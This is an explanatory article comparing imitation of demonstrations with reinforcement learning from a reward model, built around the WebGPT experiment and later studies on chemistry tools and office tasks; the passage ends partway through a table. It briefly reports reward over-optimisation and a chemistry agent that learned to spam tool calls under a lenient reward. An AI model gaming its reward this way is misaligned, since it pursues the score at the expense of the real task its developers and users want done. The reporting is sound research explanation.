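# Imitation of demonstrations and reinforcement learning from a reward model: what each adds to the answers of language models

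## The two training steps and the question of credit

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a "token", usually a short word or part of one), given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. It can then write fluently on almost any subject, but it does not reliably answer questions. Most systems that people now use for answers have gone through two further kinds of training. In the first, the model learns to copy demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done well. In the second, people compare pairs of answers, another model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce answers that this other model scores highly. Both kinds of training tend to help, but developers nearly always apply one after the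 other to the same model, which makes it hard to say how much each one improves the answers.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not always the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might extend the pattern by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. The gap is wider when the task involves a tool. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser, which it had to operate by writing commands to search, follow links, quote passages, and stop and answer. GPT-3 could read and summarise well enough, but it could not use the browser at all because nothing in its pretraining had taught it the format of the commands.

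### Behaviour cloning

A demonstration for a plain question is the question with a good answer, while one for the browser is a whole session that pairs each search, click and quotation with what the person could see at that moment. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains the model to predict what the person did next.

Researchers call the model a "policy" when they think of it as a chooser of actions or words. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is then the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions, added up over the demonstration:

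Loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

If the model gives the demonstrator's next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total, which raises the probabilities the model gives to the demonstrator's words. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data. Lambert notes that the main change when training on demonstrations is that developers leave the user's question out of the total, so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

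Later papers mostly call this procedure supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the first step in building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, SFT. That step used about 13,000 prompts, and WebGPT used about 6,000 demonstrations, both tiny amounts compared with pretraining data. In more recent work, a stronger model often provides the demonstrations instead of a person, but the loss is the same.

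During BC the model assigns probabilities to text someone else wrote, one token at a time. It never writes an answer of its own, and the loss does not measure whether a finished answer is good.

### The reward model

Measuring the quality of an answer takes human judgement, and people are not very good at expressing that judgement as a number. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that raters struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, so they asked raters to pick the best of four texts instead. Later projects mostly ask raters which of two answers to the same question is better. Each such judgement is called a comparison, and a reward model uses many comparisons to learn to score any single answer.

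To build one, engineers usually take a copy of the BC model, remove the final layer (the one that produces probabilities over words) and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that links those numbers to what raters choose. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose every answer has some hidden strength p, and a rater picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Now write each strength as eʳ, so that the score r can be any number, positive or negative. The fraction simplifies to:

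P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five points to every answer's score would change no prediction, and developers can put the zero wherever they like. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, whose recipe WebGPT follows, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set it so that the human-written summaries in their data scored zero on average.

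Training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons, where r is the reward model's score. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the preferred answer scores one point lower.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the Bradley-Terry rule "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The rule gives each answer one score, as if all raters shared a single scale, which they don't fully do. Pairs of raters on the WebGPT project agreed 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues similarly caution that their reward model captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

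The same formula helps in interpreting results. Studies in this field usually report a preference rate, the share of paired judgements in which one system's answer beats the other's, with ties counted as half. A system that wins 50 comparisons out of 100, ties 16 and loses 34 has a preference rate of 58%. The sigmoid converts a lead in points into a preference rate, so a lead of 1 point gives sigmoid(1), or about 73%. The natural logarithm of the odds converts a preference rate back into points. At 58%, the odds are 58 to 42, or 1.38, and the logarithm is 0.32, a lead of roughly a third of a point.

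| Lead in reward points | Expected preference rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.32 | 58% |
| 0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The conversion is exact for a single pair of answers but only rough for two systems, because a preference rate averages over many questions. A system that is slightly better on every question can have the same 58% preference rate as one that wins easily on some questions and loses on others.

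### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With x for the question, y for an answer that the model has just written and π_BC for the behaviour-cloned model, the aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_BC)

The first term is the reward model's score, and the second is a penalty for drifting away from the BC model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. For a single answer, the calculation divides the probability that the model in training gives the answer by the probability that the BC model gives it, then takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this value over the answers that the model in training produces, and β sets the penalty per nat.

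For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues set β to 0.02 and stopped training their largest model when it had moved about 12 nats per episode from the BC model, where an episode is one complete run from question to answer. The penalty had by then reached about 0.24 points (0.02 × 12), which is about the reward difference between a 50% preference rate and a 56% one. At 12 nats, the trained model gave its typical episode about 160,000 times the probability that the BC model would have given it. If an episode runs to a thousand tokens, this is a shift of only about 1.2% per token.

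The algorithm that did the work in all four of these OpenAI projects is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It goes round in a loop:

1. The current model answers a batch of questions, and the reward model scores each finished answer.
2. A further network, the value function, estimates at each point along the way what score to expect. The difference between the outcome and that estimate is the "advantage", which shows whether a choice turned out better or worse than usual.
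3. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, within a cap.
4. The updated model writes fresh answers, and the loop starts again.

The cap in step 3 makes the method "proximal". WebGPT used the value 0.2, so a token that had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it gets no further push upwards once it reaches 0.12. If the token did badly, the push downwards stops at 0.08. Once the probability reaches either limit, the model has to produce new answers before training can push it further in that direction.

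The cap and the KL penalty both restrict how much training changes the model. The cap limits how far one round can move the model from the previous round, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from the BC model throughout the run.

The penalty keeps the model close to the original mainly because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, mostly ones that earlier versions of the system produced. Far outside that range its scores are little better than guesses, and a procedure that searches for high scores will tend to find answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, which researchers call over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty keeps some variety in the answers and makes the model less likely to collapse onto a single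 way of responding. In the stylistic tasks that Ziegler and colleagues studied, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, the penalty was part of the task itself, because raters judged only the style and the researchers relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Lambert reports that most systems trained on human preferences still use the penalty as of 2026, though many developers who train models on reasoning problems with checkable answers switch it off.

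### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n, the system samples n answers to the same question from the BC model, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This takes extra compute every time the system answers a question, because it writes n answers instead of one. RL uses its extra compute once, during training, and the trained policy then writes a single answer.

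The gain depends on what the BC model can already produce. If one in twenty of its answers is excellent, and the reward model always picks an excellent one when there is one, the user gets an excellent answer about 19% of the time with 4 samples and about 96% with 64. If the BC model never writes an excellent answer, drawing more samples won't produce one.

The terminology is inconsistent. Nakano and colleagues call this procedure rejection sampling, and other authors call it reranking. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for a different method, in which developers then fine-tune the model on the winning answers, whereas plain best-of-n leaves the model unchanged.

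### Three questions about credit

The effects of BC and RL are hard to separate by testing a system with and without each, because the second step uses the BC model in many places. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to write the first summaries for raters to compare. They also started both the reward model and RL from a supervised model, measured the KL penalty from it, and used it as the baseline that RL had to beat. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues likewise drew most of their comparison data from supervised policies. The comparisons for WebGPT came from a mixture of models trained in various ways, but both the reward model and the RL run still started from the BC model.

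So better demonstrations can improve the final system in several ways. RL and the reward model both start from a more capable model, and raters compare better answers. Some of that benefit will look like a gain from RL, because it only appears after the RL step.

Training usually starts from demonstrations, but it does not have to. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with RL directly from a pretrained model, without demonstrations, and their raters preferred the results to those of supervised baselines. The summarisers had mostly learned to copy well-chosen sentences from the source, so it is debatable what the raters were rewarding. Skipping demonstrations could work here because a pretrained model prompted for a summary at least produces text that somebody can judge. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 would hardly ever have reached an answer using an unfamiliar browser, and RL has nothing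 to reinforce if every attempt fails.

Given all this, "did imitation or RL do the work?" is really three questions, and each needs its own comparison.

To measure what imitation adds, we should compare the BC model with the pretrained model it came from, using the best prompt anyone can write for the pretrained model. On the browser task, imitation adds nearly everything, because the pretrained model cannot attempt the task. On tasks that a pretrained model can attempt from a good prompt, the size of the gain has to be measured.

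Measuring what the reward model adds requires comparing the BC model with a system that starts from the same BC model and also uses the reward model, in whatever way. Raters preferred InstructGPT to its supervised baseline about 73% of the time, a lead of one point on the scale above. This figure measures the combined effect of the comparisons, the reward model and PPO, so it cannot show whether PPO, the RL step, was responsible for the gain.

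To find out what RL adds as a way of using the reward model, we need to test it against a method that uses the same model differently. Best-of-n is the obvious candidate. If it does as well as RL, most of the gain comes from the information in the comparisons, and PPO is one of several ways to use that information. RL might still be worth having because it needs much less compute to run after training, but that is a separate advantage. WebGPT allows an unusually direct test, because Nakano and colleagues tried BC, RL and best-of-n on the same browser task and used the same reward model for the last two.

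## The WebGPT experiment

In 2021 language models were poor at giving long answers to open questions. A standard test was ELI5, a set of about 272,000 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) kept questions that other users had voted up and used the highest-voted answer to each as the reference. The references average 130 words. Most of the questions ask why or how, so a phrase copied from a web page seldom answers them. Raters preferred the reference to the answer from Fan and colleagues' best model 86% of the time.

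Nakano and colleagues treated two parts of this problem as largely solved. The Bing search engine could find relevant pages, and GPT-3 could read and summarize them. They designed the text-only browser for the remaining part, getting GPT-3 to use a search engine the way a person would when looking into a question.

### The text browser

At every step, the model receives a written summary of the session so far. The summary contains the question, the passages the model has saved, its past actions, the part of the current page around its cursor, and the number of actions it has left. The model then outputs one command. The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary, which is the model's only memory of the earlier steps.

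| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search (with a query) | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
| Clicked on link (with its number) | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page (with some text) | Jumps to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote (with some text) | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scrolled up or down (1, 2 or 3 times) | Moves through the page |
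| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops browsing and gives no answer |

If the model writes anything else, nothing happens and it loses an action. In the main tests it had at most 100.

In one example from the paper, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The first action is a search in much the same words. The second opens one of the results, a page about gifts from crows on a birdwatching site. The third saves a sentence from that page, according to which crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give presents to humans. The fourth returns to the search results. The summary now lists the four actions and the saved sentence, displays the results page again, and shows that 96 actions are left. An obvious next move would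 be to open the other visible result, a guide to making friends with crows.

Browsing stops when the model gives an End command, when it runs out of actions, or when the saved passages reach a maximum total length. If the model has saved at least one passage, the answering phase begins. The model writes its answer from only the question and the numbered passages, each with the title of its page and the name of the website. It cannot go back to check anything, so the answer depends heavily on which passages it saved.

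Another question, which Nakano and colleagues picked at random from the ELI5 test set, was why we treat certain words as "bad". The best system had saved five passages from the websites of a public radio station, a university's news service and a language-learning company. It replied in one paragraph that there is no single reason, because each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures. It added that such words tend to concern bodily functions or to insult people's religion, skin colour or ability, and that people use them when they feel strong emotions. All the citations point to two passages from the radio station's page, and the last sentence follows that page almost word for word. The answer is a competent summary of one good source and adds little to it.

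To make it harder for the model to copy existing answers, the researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The human data came from 56 contractors, most of whom had a university degree. The five most active supplied about half of it. The contractors gave demonstrations by answering questions in a graphical version of the model's browser, with essentially the same information and commands. They produced 6,209 demonstrations, 5,711 of them on ELI5 questions. The rest covered trivia, school science, fact-checking and questions people had written while trying out the system.

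The contractors also made 21,548 comparisons, nearly all on ELI5 questions. A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrating and 3,600 hours of comparing. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Even counting only those 16,000, the reward model took more human labour than the imitation step.

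Comparing two answers took ten minutes because the rating procedure had many steps. In the full procedure, the rater read an answer with its references, judged how trustworthy the references were, and rated how well they supported each claim and how relevant each claim was. After doing the same for the other answer, the rater compared the two on unsupported and irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, raters had to complete every step for only a tenth of the comparisons and could go straight to the verdict for the rest.

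The instructions left the verdict to raters' judgement but gave a rough order of priority. Unsupported information mattered most, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra helpful information, then coherence and correct citation, and finally the amount of irrelevant material.

Raters counted a claim as "supported" if it was common knowledge or had a reliable reference behind it. They did not have to find out whether it was true, which would have been slow and subjective. The system collects quotations mainly because a rater can check a claim against a passage in a minute or two, while checking whether it is true may take an expert. The drawback is that a false claim can pass if its source looks reliable.

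Training the reward model used only the final verdict from each comparison, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. Having the model also predict some of the other ratings did not make it noticeably more accurate. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. Because these rates are so similar, much of the disagreement probably comes from close calls, and less of it from raters misunderstanding the instructions.

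### Training on separate questions

Nakano and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At each size, they trained a BC model and a reward model, and used the reward model for both RL and best-of-n.

BC, reward modelling and RL used separate sets of questions, which makes one step less likely to distort the next. If RL reused the BC questions, it would probably start from answers better than the model's usual ones, because the model had already trained on people's answers to those questions.

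For RL, 90% of the questions came from ELI5 and the rest from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The researchers noticed that differences in how the model wrote its answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than differences in how it browsed, although writing takes far fewer steps. So they had the model write 16 answers instead of one from the quotations it collected in each browsing session, which roughly halved the number of samples needed for training. The 175B model went through 18 rounds of PPO. Each round lasted several hours and collected about 65,000 pieces of output, each a command or a stretch of answer.

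Best-of-n required much more browsing than the RL model because each of the n answers came from a separate session with its own searches and quotations. With 64 samples and up to 100 actions per session, one question could take 6,400 actions, compared with 100 for the RL model.

### RL and best-of-64 against the same baseline

At 175B, raters preferred the RL model to the BC model 58% of the time. They preferred best-of-64, which chooses among 64 answers from the unchanged BC model, to the BC model 68% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.32 and 0.75 reward points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as RL. Since both were compared with the BC model, the 0.43-point difference gives a rough estimate that raters would prefer best-of-64 to RL about 61% of the time.

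RL's gain of 0.32 points was about as large as the estimated gain from making the BC model thirteen times larger. Doubling the number of parameters in the BC model raised its score by roughly 0.09 points, although the trend was noisy, according to a separate reward model that the researchers kept for evaluation. Going from 13B to 175B is a little under four doublings, or about 0.34 points. The gain from RL is modest as a preference rate but would be expensive to get by scale alone. The comparison was also demanding for RL, since careful tuning of the BC model had already closed much of an earlier gap between the two.

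The researchers also combined RL with best-of-n, drawing the n answers from the RL model instead of the BC model. This gave little benefit over best-of-n alone, so they left RL out of the final system for simplicity. The WebGPT they compared with people and tested on benchmarks is a BC model with best-of-n. The largest version takes the best of 64 answers, the 13B version the best of 16 and the 760M version the best of 4. These pairings made efficient use of three different amounts of compute per question.

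The 68% result is fairly clear evidence that the reward model improved the answers. Picking one of the 64 answers at random would have been no better than taking a single answer from the BC model, so the improvement had to come from the reward model's ability to tell good answers from worse ones. This ability helps more when there are more answers to choose from, as there were with 64 browsing sessions. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that even best-of-4 gave a significant boost, and suggests that best-of-64 may have beaten RL partly because it could visit many more websites.

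The 58% result also depends on the reward model, but through PPO training. Neither figure measures what imitation added, because the BC model is on both sides of each comparison.

### WebGPT against human answers

On ELI5 questions that the system had not trained on, raters preferred the 175B best-of-64 model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The raters followed the same procedure as for the training comparisons, and the model and the demonstrators had written their answers in the same browser, with references and in a similar style. The two were about level on factual accuracy, so the model's lead came from other qualities of its answers.

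OpenAI attributes the system's win over the demonstrators to human feedback in its summary of the project, since the system had learned from the same kind of demonstrations that it beat. Nakano and colleagues reason similarly, though they allow that a model could in principle slightly outperform its demonstrators by imitation alone if it made fewer mistakes.

Raters preferred the answers of the system with reward-model selection to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, a lead of 0.24 in log-odds. The same system led the BC model by 0.75. If these leads add up across the two comparisons, the BC model was about 0.5 behind the demonstrators, and raters would have preferred its answers to theirs roughly 37% of the time. This estimate could be off by several percentage points, because preference rates do not combine exactly. It suggests that imitation took a model that could not operate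 the browser most of the way to the human standard, and that selection by the reward model raised it slightly above that standard.

The human demonstrators were paid generalists who spent about 15 minutes on each question, while the system made 64 attempts and showed only the best. Its lead over them therefore does not mean that it would outperform specialists.

Raters also compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers and preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed criteria, and asked them which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues, which used much less computing power, had won only 23% of such comparisons.

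Nakano and colleagues consider the 69% less meaningful than the 56%, even though it is higher. Reddit answers have no references, so the raters had trouble checking either side. WebGPT's style differs from that of a Reddit post, so raters could often have guessed which was which. Some Reddit answers relied on links that the raters were told not to open. Many questions on the forum also attract only a few low-effort answers, which are easy to beat. For the question about "bad" words, the top-voted answer does little more than recommend a podcast on the subject.

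The Reddit comparison tests the whole system, including its search engine, demonstrations, reward model and 64 attempts, against answers that people wrote for another purpose. Removing any one of those parts might have lowered the figure, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

### Misconceptions and trivia

Two further tests used questions with known answers. One was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception or superstition. A model trained to continue human text may well repeat these mistakes. With the default prompt, for example, GPT-3 replied that anyone who smashes a mirror will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions than smaller models of the same family, possibly because they had learned human misconceptions more thoroughly.

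The scoring has two parts, truth and informativeness, because a model can avoid every falsehood by declining to answer. Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. Their "helpful" prompt instructs the model to beware of common myths and to reply that it has no comment unless it is certain. With this prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions.

| System | True | True and informative |
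|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT 175B, best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| Human with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The share of answers that were both true and informative (second column) is the more useful measure. A better prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were also informative, because the model mostly declined to answer instead of making false statements. WebGPT almost always tried to answer and still made fewer false statements.

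WebGPT also fell well short of the human, who had only about two minutes per question. Some of its failures came from poor sources. Asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, it replied that wishes can come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues suspect the cause was unfamiliar material, since the ELI5 training questions were not written to mislead and gave the model little practice at recognizing unreliable pages.

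The comparison has two problems. Lin and colleagues had tested many of their questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which biases the test against that model, although with the "helpful" prompt it scored about the same on questions they had not filtered this way. WebGPT's answers were too long for the test, so the researchers cut them to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence. By accident, this left 74 answers empty, about 3% of the total across the three model sizes, and these counted as true. Neither problem is large enough to explain the rise from 21% to 54% in the share of answers that were both true and informative.

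Model size does not explain WebGPT's advantage either, because even its 760M version, choosing the best of only four answers, beat the 175B GPT-3 on both measures, whichever prompt GPT-3 was given. Some combination of web access, demonstrations and the reward model more than made up for GPT-3 having about 230 times as many parameters.

The researchers' explanation is that WebGPT draws on reliable sources, partly because Bing filters its results and partly because they instructed contractors to value trustworthy references. If so, WebGPT's performance is partly due to the search engine, which the project did not train. The preference for good sources could have come from the demonstrations, the comparisons or both. A TruthfulQA score for the BC model without best-of-n would have helped to settle this, but the published results cover only the complete systems.

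The trivia test isolates the BC model. The researchers had the 175B BC model, with no best-of-n and no RL, research questions from TriviaQA. Its answers were far too long for a test that expects a name or a date, so they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 on 256 questions to extract the short answer. As a control, they fine-tuned a further copy in the same way but without WebGPT's research. The copy with the research got 69.5% of the questions right, and the control got 58.7%.

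Some TriviaQA test questions closely resemble ones in the training set, so a model can do well on them from memory. On questions with no such overlap, web research raised accuracy from 39.0% to 52.4%. This is consistent with the benefit coming from looking things up, which helps most when the model does not already know the answer.

This gain came from imitation and browsing together, since the reward model had no part in it. It is hard to divide the gain between the two because neither would have helped without the other. But another result suggests that reading documents mattered more than searching for them as people do. UnitedQA-E, a system that answers from retrieved documents without training on demonstrations of browsing, scored 68.9% on the same test. It had trained on many more TriviaQA questions than WebGPT, which probably helped it, and it did worse on the questions without overlap,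 at 44.3%. Imitation was necessary for GPT-3 to use this particular browser, but there were other ways to give a model access to documents.

### Results from another period

Nobody can now repeat the experiment exactly, because WebGPT depended on a search service that Microsoft scheduled to shut down on August 11, 2025 (*Bing Search API retirement*). *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that public tests such as TruthfulQA inevitably end up in the training data of new models, so a high score today may partly reflect memorization and is hard to compare with WebGPT's 75%.

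Models can now handle much harder searches. In August 2026, OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, measured 89.0% accuracy for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find facts on the web, with a budget of 25 search turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists browsing among the abilities on which that 2026 model set a new standard, and reinforcement learning among the investments behind it. WebGPT's absolute scores are now of historical interest. Its preference rates of 58% and 68% remain more useful because the systems behind them shared a base model, a browser and a reward model, but they reflect only one reward model, trained on about 16,000 comparisons, and one RL run of 18 rounds.

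## How studies separate the two effects

GPT-3 could not use the browser in WebGPT without demonstrations, so testing RL alone would have been pointless. Many other tasks are easier for a model to start on, which lets researchers compare four versions of the model, trained with BC, RL, both or neither.

### What counts as a contribution

Each of the four versions is called an arm of the experiment. Suppose that on a test with a maximum score of 100, the untrained arm scores 20, the BC-only arm 50, the RL-only arm 40, and the arm with both 60.

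| Quantity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| BC alone | BC only − untrained | +30 |
| RL alone | RL only − untrained | +20 |
| BC on top of RL | both − RL only | +20 |
| RL on top of BC | both − BC only | +10 |
| Interaction | total gain − (BC alone + RL alone) | 40 − 50 = −10 |

People use "contribution" for any of the first four rows. RL adds 20 points to the untrained model here but only 10 to a model that has already had BC. The interaction is the second gain minus the first. If it is negative, the steps overlap, and the model has already learned from the demonstrations some of what it would have learned from RL. A positive interaction means that each step works better with the other. On a task like WebGPT's, the scores might be 0 untrained, 0 with RL only, 50 with BC only and 60 with both. RL would then add nothing alone but 10 points after BC.

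Most papers report scores for the untrained model, the model after BC, and the model after BC and then RL. In the first example, BC adds 30 of the 40 points by this count and RL adds 10. If we count RL first, the same four scores give each step 20 points.

Financial analysts have the same difficulty when they divide a portfolio's return among investment decisions. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an extreme example in which the first of two features counted gets all the credit. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each part's gain over every possible order of adding the parts. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that these shares still add up to the full difference. With two steps there are only two orders, so in the first example BC gets 25 points and RL gets 15. This is a reasonable way to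 divide the interaction, but developers seldom need these shares. A developer who already has a BC model wants to know how much RL would add to it, which is 10 points.

"BC on top of RL" means the difference between a model trained only with RL and one trained with BC and then RL. RL is counted first, but BC still comes first in training. Training with RL first produces a different model, and probably a worse one, since in *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining the two steps, fine-tuning on demonstrations after RL gave worse results on all the benchmarks.

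BC before RL can also hurt performance. In *Genesis* (2026), a project on reasoning about images, a 32-billion-parameter model did best with RL alone, and adding BC first lowered its scores on math-heavy tests. The paper attributes this to imitation tying the model too closely to the annotated reasoning, which made it harder for RL to find other valid ways to reason.

### Four arms on chemistry questions

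In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran all four arms on chemistry questions that each need two to six calls to software tools. One question asks for a compound's identifier in a public database and its molecular weight, which the model looks up using the identifier.

The benchmark supplies a correct sequence of calls for every question. The researchers turned 1,394 of these sequences into demonstrations, each ending with an answer in a full sentence. For RL, they used 1,566 questions and, instead of a reward model, a program that scored the model's calls against the correct ones. They trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no value function and compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question. The pass rate in the table is the percentage of final answers to 200 test questions that another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged correct.

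| Model | Untrained | BC only | RL only | Both | RL on top of BC | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.0 | 65.5 | 60.0 | 68.5 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 64.0 | −5.5 | −43.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 68.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 |

Behavior cloning (BC) alone beat reinforcement learning (RL) alone on all three models, by 5.5 to 8.5 points. The effect of adding RL to BC is much less certain. With 200 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and a gain of 3 points amounts to only six questions.

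Llama's interaction of −43.5 is largely a result of how big the separate gains were. BC alone added 45 points to a starting score of 24.5, and RL alone added 38. If the two gains had added up, the model would have passed 107.5% of the questions. Each was more than half of the possible improvement, so they had to overlap.

Dariani and colleagues give two reasons for BC's lead. First, both steps used the same correct sequences, but BC trained the model on each token, while RL reduced each attempt to a single number. Second, the reward did not depend on the final answer, which is all that the pass rate measures, and only the demonstrations showed the model how to report a result.

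The effect of leaving the final answer out of the reward is clearest on Llama. Tool F1 is high when a model makes the right calls and few others. BC alone and RL alone had nearly the same tool F1, at 94.75 and 94.47, but their pass rates were 7 points apart. Running RL after BC raised tool F1 to 95.93 and lowered the pass rate from 69.5 to 64.0, so RL improved the tool calls, which its reward measured, while the answers, if anything, got worse.

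Changing the reward can change the result far more than this. The researchers tried a reward that credited each correct call but didn't penalise extra ones. Under RL alone, Qwen-2.5-7B learned to make about 18 calls per question, although the correct sequences average about three. In 97% of attempts it used up its budget without answering. Its tool F1 fell from 85.6 before training to 32.8. With the same algorithm and questions, but a reward that also penalised extra calls, its F1 rose from 85.6 to 92.1.

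Which step helps more also depends on the data. In *KBQA-R1* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer questions by querying a large database of facts. RL alone scored higher than BC alone on the WebQSP question set (75.2 to 72.1) but lower on GrailQA (75.1 to 80.2), and the two were within a point of each other on a third set. This may be partly because GrailQA had about 29,000 demonstrations, while the other two sets had only about 1,500 each. Using both steps gave the best score on all three.

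An estimate of how much behavior cloning or reinforcement learning contributes therefore applies only to the reward, demonstrations and test used in the study. Even then, it can be wrong if the study's arms differ in some way unrelated to either method.

### Tuning the baseline

A weak baseline can make training seem more effective than it is. An earlier chemistry system, CheMatAgent, recorded a pass rate of 22.5% for untrained Qwen-2.5-7B. With the prompt and tool-calling procedure that Dariani and colleagues used, the same model's pass rate was 54.0%. Against the lower figure, training would seem to have added 46 points, but more than two thirds of that gain would be due to the new procedure. Dariani and colleagues avoided this problem by running every arm, trained or untrained, under the same procedure.

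The BC arm needs equally careful tuning. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the early gap between BC and RL by tuning only the BC model's sampling temperature and the number of passes through the demonstrations (epochs).

Developers often stop BC when the loss on held-out demonstrations stops falling. In WebGPT, the reward model's score for the answers usually kept improving after that point. The loss measures how well a model predicts one demonstrator's exact words, and a model can get worse at this while its answers are still improving. If the researchers had stopped at the lowest loss, they would have credited RL with an improvement that a little more BC could have provided.

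Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likely ones. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, WebGPT's temperature of 0.8 lowers the second probability to 6%. RL also tends to make a model's choices less random. If a study compared an RL model with a BC model sampled at a needlessly high temperature, the measured benefit of RL would include an effect that a developer can get by lowering the BC model's temperature.

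Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared RL with fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions to number puzzles. To guard against a weak baseline, Chaudhry used 27 training runs to find good settings for the fine-tuning, but used one existing recipe for RL without tuning it. RL still scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on test problems.

Two more runs kept the RL recipe but replaced the reward. One rewarded attempts at random, and the other rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong. The models scored 47.7% and 63.7%, both below the untrained model's 67.3%, while the comparable run with the real reward scored 78.7%. These were single runs, but they make it unlikely that RL training would have produced the gain regardless of the reward. When the models sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most likely token, the reward for stating an answer raised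 accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. Researchers who measured only sampled accuracy could easily have mistaken better formatting for better reasoning.

The BC model that scores highest may not be the best one to start RL from. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models that scored higher after BC ended up weaker after identical RL, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) looks for better ways to predict the final result. A thorough study would therefore tune two BC models separately, one to compare with RL and one to start RL from.

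### Matching the data

A model trained with RL after BC has usually seen more questions than one trained with BC alone, and the extra questions might explain why it does better. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-R²*, using a 4-billion-parameter model that produces reports, spreadsheets and other office files. They had 4,000 tasks, each with a demonstration by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Their main model learned from 3,000 demonstrations and then trained with RL on the remaining 1,000 tasks. A control model learned from all 4,000 demonstrations and had no RL. They tested both models on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, and used another model to grade the finished files.

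| Training | GDPval score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.4 |
| BC on 3,000 tasks | 45.3 |
| BC on 4,000 tasks | 45.5 |
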